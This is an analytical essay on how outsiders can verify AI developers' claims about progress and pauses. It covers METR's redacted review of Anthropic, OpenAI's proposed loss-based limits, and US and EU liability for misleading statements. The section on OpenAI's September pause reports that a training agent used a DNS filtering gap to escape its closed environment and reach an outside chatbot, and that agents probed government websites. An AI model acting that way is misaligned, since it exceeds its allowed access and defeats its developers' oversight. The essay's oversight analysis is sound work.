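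According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to its review of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data, which included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR worked from records and interviews and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how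 it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

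The inspection also uncovered an estimate that Anthropic had left out of its public statements. In August, the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two, and the company thought the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was consistent with the private estimate, but many readers would have pictured a number well short of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

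Readers can't check most of this. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had used its power to redact and whether the findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic had cut most of the key evidence, which it said could help other developers: intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The bottlenecks are the most interesting part for anyone wondering about limits. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. He regrets that the analysis behind this was redacted.

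METR is more credible than Anthropic on such a question because it gains less from the answer. It has also disagreed with Anthropic in public, writing in its review of the company's February risk report that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). But METR needs Anthropic's permission to come back, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its access. One member of the team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

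### When inspection reveals too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described this problem for weapons in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An arms agreement needs monitoring thorough enough to show whether each state is complying, but that may expose a state's weaknesses to its enemies. Often no level of inspection is both informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other, so both keep arming even though they would prefer to stop. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where inspectors who could show that the country had disarmed could also have learned things useful for attacking it.

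Inspectors who see more valuable secrets will generally have more that they can't repeat, and two METR reviews of Anthropic fit this pattern. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. A few weeks later, the team with far deeper access could not publish most of its best evidence. The two reviews covered different subjects, so access may not explain the whole difference.

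The states Coe and Vaynman describe had to reveal themselves to an enemy or to inspectors who might tell an enemy what they saw. A developer can ease this problem by using an evaluator that keeps secrets, but the public must then rely on the evaluator's judgement. METR itself wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The evaluator could reduce this reliance over time by publishing a hash of the unredacted report, then the report itself a year or two later, when the methods in it had lost most of their commercial value.

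A developer that claims an approach has hit its limits can show the scale of its attempt with a meter reading and the result with one figure from a sealed test, which give rivals little to copy. Showing that the attempt was competent reveals much more, because the developer has to disclose its data mixture, its settings and its methods for finding faults. These would be useful to rivals whether or not the approach still works.

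Companies' views of what they must keep secret can also change quickly. AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, strongly suspected in November that METR's unredacted report contained Anthropic's loss figures, though he had no inside information. Anthropic published its loss curve a month after the redactions, once OpenAI had published its own. If Calvin was right, a competitor's example led Anthropic to release what it had recently withheld.

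### A shared limit based on loss

OpenAI published its curve as part of a proposal. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki says he expects further transformative abilities once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to set shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone towards that would be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's unreleased model was at 0.732. At the pace Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured since February 2026, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four.

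A limit on how low a model's loss may go would give every company near it a reason to report a loss higher than the true one. Inspectors would have to find out whether a developer is hiding how well its training works, as they would with a false claim that an approach has hit its limits. If they could do this reliably, their work would also provide regular, independent measurements for checking what executives say about pretraining.

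凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Kaplan welcomed the sharing of loss data but raised several objections to a limit based on it. Loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Companies could easily game it by training in a way that worsens the figure without weakening the model. They might also shift their effort to reinforcement learning, where Kaplan thinks the risk of models departing from human intentions may be greater. Anthropic says it has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The companies' loss figures also aren't comparable, so the same number would mean different things at different companies.

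The difference in units looks like the easiest problem to fix. OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim that adjusting for tokenizers isn't hard, and a common test set would remove much of the remaining difference. Units matter even less when judging a claim of limits, because the question is usually whether one developer's own loss has stopped falling.

Gaming is a more serious problem. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expects it to be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities a company cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be simple, but thinks most other plausible measures would be even easier to manipulate. Larsen and colleagues point out that honest changes can look like cheating. If a company starts training models to predict several tokens at once, its ordinary loss may get worse for reasons unrelated to the limit, and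 an auditor would have to decide what counts.

Measuring loss better wouldn't resolve the problem Kaplan raises about reinforcement learning. He proposes also tracking the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants auditors inside the companies to verify the figures for models outsiders can't use. But the METR assessment attempted to measure the speed of AI research from the inside, and its range of 1.3 to 3 shows how rough that measure still is. Loss is worth keeping alongside the other measures because it is precise, though incomplete.

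One difficulty Pachocki himself listed is that nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach on OpenAI's test. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.732 to 0.70 would remove about 24% of the loss that better models could still eliminate. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove about 7%. If a developer claimed it had nearly reached the floor, even a perfect record of its loss couldn't settle whether that was true.

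A working limit would also make plateaus harder to interpret. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could catch up quickly if the limit ended. Their published loss would stay flat in the meantime, and an outsider who didn't know why might conclude that pretraining had stopped yielding improvements.

They still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party decides disputes. Pachocki didn't name one in his post, but in his September essay he had suggested that a network of auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety requirements for further development.

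### OpenAI's September pause

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI gave its account of a real halt in a document called "Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities". *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, describes the document. On 20 September, an agent working on an information-retrieval task in a closed training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot outside. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it within another three. The company blocked the route in two layers of its defences. It paused training, evaluation and tool-using work with its latest models, while ChatGPT and its other public services carried on. It said it would abandon the training run involved and start a new one with more alignment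 measures.

Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing a review of several incidents on federal websites that summer. The pause was the company's second in three months, and OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

An inspector could verify the incident from the monitoring system's logs, if the system had sent copies to a machine that OpenAI couldn't alter. The halt is harder to verify, because the inspector would have to prove that no large training run was going on anywhere. Electricity meters wouldn't be enough, since OpenAI could halt training, rent the idle chips to customers, and use as much power as before. The inspector would need signed records of the work on every large cluster, and a definition of "latest models"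 precise enough to show whether smaller experiments and data preparation could continue. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but an inspector couldn't tell from the release date when training stopped or restarted.

Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it had met the condition for resuming, because the condition refers to the company's own confidence. If OpenAI had listed the planned safeguards and tests and published a hash of the list on the day of the pause, an examiner could have checked later whether the company had completed them.

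The reason for the pause needs separate evidence. A company could in principle say it had stopped a run for safety when the run was failing for technical reasons. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and the account of the DNS escape is specific enough that it would be awkward to invent. The run's loss curve up to 20 September would help settle the question. If loss was falling about as fast as OpenAI had forecast before the run began, the company gave up something valuable when it stopped. If loss had stalled weeks earlier, the safety explanation might still be true, but the decision to stop would be weaker evidence for it.

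## Legal liability for false or misleading statements

A court can order a developer to hand over loss curves and internal messages that outside examiners have no right to see. It can also make the developer pay for a false statement, which imposes the lying cost in Kartik's model. Whether a developer could be liable for claiming that an approach has hit its limits depends on how the claim was worded and who lost money by believing it.

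### What counts as securities fraud

The main American rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of any security. It also forbids half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out. It covers shares in private companies as well as listed ones, so it applies to OpenAI, which is not listed.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. When an event is uncertain, courts consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be. A 5% chance that a research approach has failed could therefore be material for a company that has staked $100 billion on it.

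Investors who sue must also show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Under a 1995 law, they must set out facts that strongly suggest this before they can demand the company's documents. Outsiders who suspect a developer of lying about a training run would therefore need a leaked message or a former employee willing to talk to proceed with a suit.

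A company that says nothing is usually not liable under SEC Rule 10b-5(b), which bans misleading statements. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that an omission violates this rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A developer that never mentions a bad training run has therefore told no half-truth, though another law may require it to disclose the run. A chief executive who describes the run but omits that engineers have since fixed the fault faces a much greater risk of liability.

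### Three sentences, judged separately

The statement "scaling is over" is probably too vague to support a lawsuit. Courts regularly dismiss complaints about vague optimism, such as a claim that a company is well placed for growth, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. They would have little reason to treat vague pessimism differently. But an opinion can mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it, or knows of facts that undercut it and withholds them. A chief executive who said "scaling is over" a week after seeing excellent results from a larger model could not rely on the phrase's vagueness as a defense.

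"Our last training run brought no gain" is a statement about the past, and the company's own records would show whether it was true. It would be the easiest of the three to challenge, provided the run mattered to investors. McCandlish's claim that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations is the same kind of statement.

"We expect slower progress" is a forecast, and the U.S. Code protects some forecasts through a safe harbour. In a private suit, a company isn't liable for a forward-looking statement if it labels the statement as one and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without the warnings, investors lose unless they prove that an executive officer who made or approved the statement actually knew it was false or misleading, and was not just reckless. A company could therefore benefit from keeping its executives away from the training results.

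The protection covers financial projections, management's plans, and the assumptions behind them, so a court would have to decide whether a prediction about technical progress alone qualifies. It doesn't restrict suits by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It also excludes initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public, and companies that don't yet have to file regular reports. The law firm Venable's guide *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) says private companies can still use an older, judge-made doctrine under which clear warnings may shield a forecast from liability.

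If Anthropic had written "we expect slower progress" in its IPO prospectus, the safe harbour would not have applied. The same words could qualify on an earnings call after its listing if they came with suitable warnings. In *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*, the law professor Amanda Rose links the IPO exclusion to companies' reluctance to publish projections when they go public, which she thinks harms reasonable investors. Investors may therefore hear least about a developer's expectations when they are first deciding whether to buy.

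The safe harbour creates no duty to update a forecast, either. If a developer sincerely predicts slow progress in January and makes a breakthrough in March, the safe harbour does not require it to correct the January statement, even if rivals and investors are still relying on it.

### False gloom in the history of fraud law

The SEC wrote Rule 10b-5 in response to false pessimism. In 1942, SEC lawyers in Boston learned that a company president was talking down his company's earnings while buying its shares. The law at the time forbade fraud by sellers of shares but not by buyers, so the new rule covered both.

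A mining case from the 1960s is closer to a false claim of limits. Texas Gulf Sulphur found signs of a huge ore deposit in Canada, and its president told the exploration team to keep quiet while the company bought the surrounding land. When newspapers reported a find in April 1964, the company issued a statement playing it down. Four days later it confirmed a major discovery. An appeals court held in 1968 that the rule could cover such a statement even if the company hadn't meant to affect its share price. A trial judge later found the statement misleading, and some shareholders who had sold because of it won damages.

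The Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that only actual buyers and sellers of securities can claim damages under Rule 10b-5. Manor Drug Stores had complained that Blue Chip Stamps issued an overly pessimistic prospectus to discourage it from buying shares that an antitrust settlement required Blue Chip to offer cheaply. A rival AI developer that cancels a training run because of a misleading statement couldn't claim damages under the rule, since it hasn't bought or sold a security. An investor who sold Nvidia shares in response to what OpenAI said about its own research would also struggle, because two appeals courts have limited these suits to people who traded the shares the statement was about.

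Suppose a listed developer falsely says that its last training run brought no improvement, and its share price falls from $100 to $80 and stays there until the truth comes out. If investors sell 10 million shares at that price, they could claim about $200 million. A rival that believed the statement and lost $10 billion of future business could claim nothing under this rule.

IPO law is weighted even more towards penalizing overly optimistic statements. Buyers can sue a company over a false statement in its registration documents without proving intent, but they recover money only if the shares lose value. Buyers who paid too little because the documents were too pessimistic have nothing to claim.

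Falsely pessimistic statements are also harder to notice than falsely optimistic ones. Investors misled by optimism still own the shares when the truth comes out, so they see the loss, and lawyers watch for sudden falls in price. By the time pessimism is shown to be false, the investors it misled have already sold. Intent is harder to prove too, because executives who own shares seldom want the price to drop. An exception would be a developer that understated its progress and then bought shares cheaply from its own employees, much as the company president did in 1942.

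### What a misled rival could try

The Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising, lets companies sue over a competitor's false claims in advertising or promotion. Under a 2014 Supreme Court decision, the company suing must have been harmed by deceived customers withholding their business. If a developer told customers that a competitor's giant model was pointless and they cancelled their contracts, the competitor might have a case. The Act would not cover a laboratory that was itself misled into dropping a line of research.

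Competition law can apply to deception by a company that has a monopoly or is close to getting one. In 2001, an appeals court found that Microsoft had broken the law partly by deceiving software developers, who thought its tools produced Java programs that would run on any system, when the programs could depend on Windows. The case is fairly similar to misleading a rival about research, because in both cases the people deceived are making technical decisions.

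Some courts presume that a false statement does little harm to competition. To overcome this presumption, a company that sues may have to show that the audience lacked the knowledge to judge the statement and that competitors couldn't easily correct it. A frontier AI developer would struggle to argue that it lacked that knowledge. It would also have to show that the speaker had enough market power, which is difficult while several companies have models of similar quality.

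A rival developer could sue for ordinary fraud without showing market power or a purchase of shares. It would have to prove that the speaker lied, that the speaker meant or expected the rival to act on the lie, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that the lie caused the rival's loss. A judge might well ask why an experienced laboratory trusted a competitor's statement instead of running a small test. People who merely came to believe that AI had stalled would usually have no financial loss to claim for.

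### What Anthropic told investors

Ingram's *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (2026) reports that Anthropic published its IPO prospectus on 26 October 2026 and that its shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83. SiliconANGLE's *The hidden threat in Anthropic's prospectus* (2026) counts 88 risk factors over 93 pages. Its columnist complains that they omit the possibility that the company's average costs will rise as it grows.

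The prospectus describes research that is speeding up and becoming harder for people to follow. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) quotes a warning that Anthropic's models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". The company also said it might become less able to measure whether models are aligned. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals if it fails at this.

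*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of a passage that Anthropic changed twice before selling any shares. In October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for AI-driven research doubling the pace of progress. On 10 November, it said it had determined that it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

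The first change matters legally because courts have allowed investors to sue companies that described something as only a possibility when it had already happened. It also matters for honest mistakes, since a company that hasn't noticed its own research accelerating could sincerely tell investors to expect slower progress.

The later claim is harder to test. Zinner points out that Anthropic doesn't say which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that sceptics may see such talk as publicity, since a prospectus also helps to sell shares. Liability to buyers gives Anthropic a reason not to exaggerate, but a forecast without a date or a number would be hard to prove false.

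Readers also learn little from a risk factor that every careful lawyer would include. The SEC's chairman called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers" in a speech described in Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). Suppose a developer whose methods had hit their limit would have a 95% chance of warning that they might stop improving, and a developer whose methods hadn't would have a 90% chance. A reader who thought there was a 30% chance that a developer's methods had hit their limit should raise that only to 31% after seeing the warning.

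OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that it submitted a draft confidentially in June, and by late October Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected the listing in 2027. Rules against "gun-jumping" restrict what a company preparing an IPO may say to stir up demand for its shares. They give its executives a reason to be careful with boasts, but less reason to be careful with gloomy remarks, which are unlikely to raise demand. The SEC's chairman said in May that he would welcome changes to these rules, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026).

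### The SEC's cases over exaggerated AI

The SEC's best-known AI cases all concern companies that claimed too much:

| Company and date | What it claimed | What the SEC said was true | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, March 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had no such capability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It couldn't support the claim | $175,000 penalty |
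| Joonko, June 2024 | Its AI helped large customers find job candidates | Its founder lied about customers, revenue and technology while raising at least $21 million | Suit against the founder, with parallel criminal charges |
| Rimar Capital, October 2024 | It had an AI-driven trading platform | The platform didn't exist as described | $310,000 in penalties |
| Presto Automation, January 2025 | Its AI took restaurants' drive-through orders without staff | Most orders needed human help | No penalty, given its cooperation and finances |
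| Nate, April 2025 | Its AI completed online purchases automatically | Contract workers did it by hand, while the founder raised over $42 million | Suit against the founder, with parallel criminal charges |

The SEC could establish most of these facts by checking whether a product existed and who was doing the work. It never had to judge whether a research approach still had promise. The fines would also matter little to a frontier developer, although the criminal charges against two founders would worry any executive. Ju's study found that pressure from technological rivals pushes companies towards overstating their AI investment, so the SEC may be pursuing overstatement because it is more common than understatement.

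An SEC settlement is now weaker evidence of what happened. Governance Intelligence reports that in 2026 the SEC dropped its rule barring defendants who settle from denying the allegations, so a company can pay a penalty and still insist that it told the truth.

### AI laws in California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety framework. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

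This law wouldn't normally cover the claim that "scaling is over" because the claim isn't about catastrophic risk. The law might apply if a developer used the claim to argue that its next model couldn't be dangerous. Even then, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 1% of the $160 million estimated earlier for a run of 10^26 operations. If a false statement led a rival to cancel just one such run, the developer that made it could easily gain more than it risked.

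The EU's AI Act has much larger fines but protects a narrower audience. The European Commission can request documents and information from providers of general-purpose models, and can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that rate, 3% of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion.

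This provision doesn't cover interviews, conference talks or posts on X. A chief executive who falsely said on a podcast that the last training run had brought no gain would not violate it. But the company could face the full fine if it gave the same false answer to a formal request from the Commission for the results of that run.
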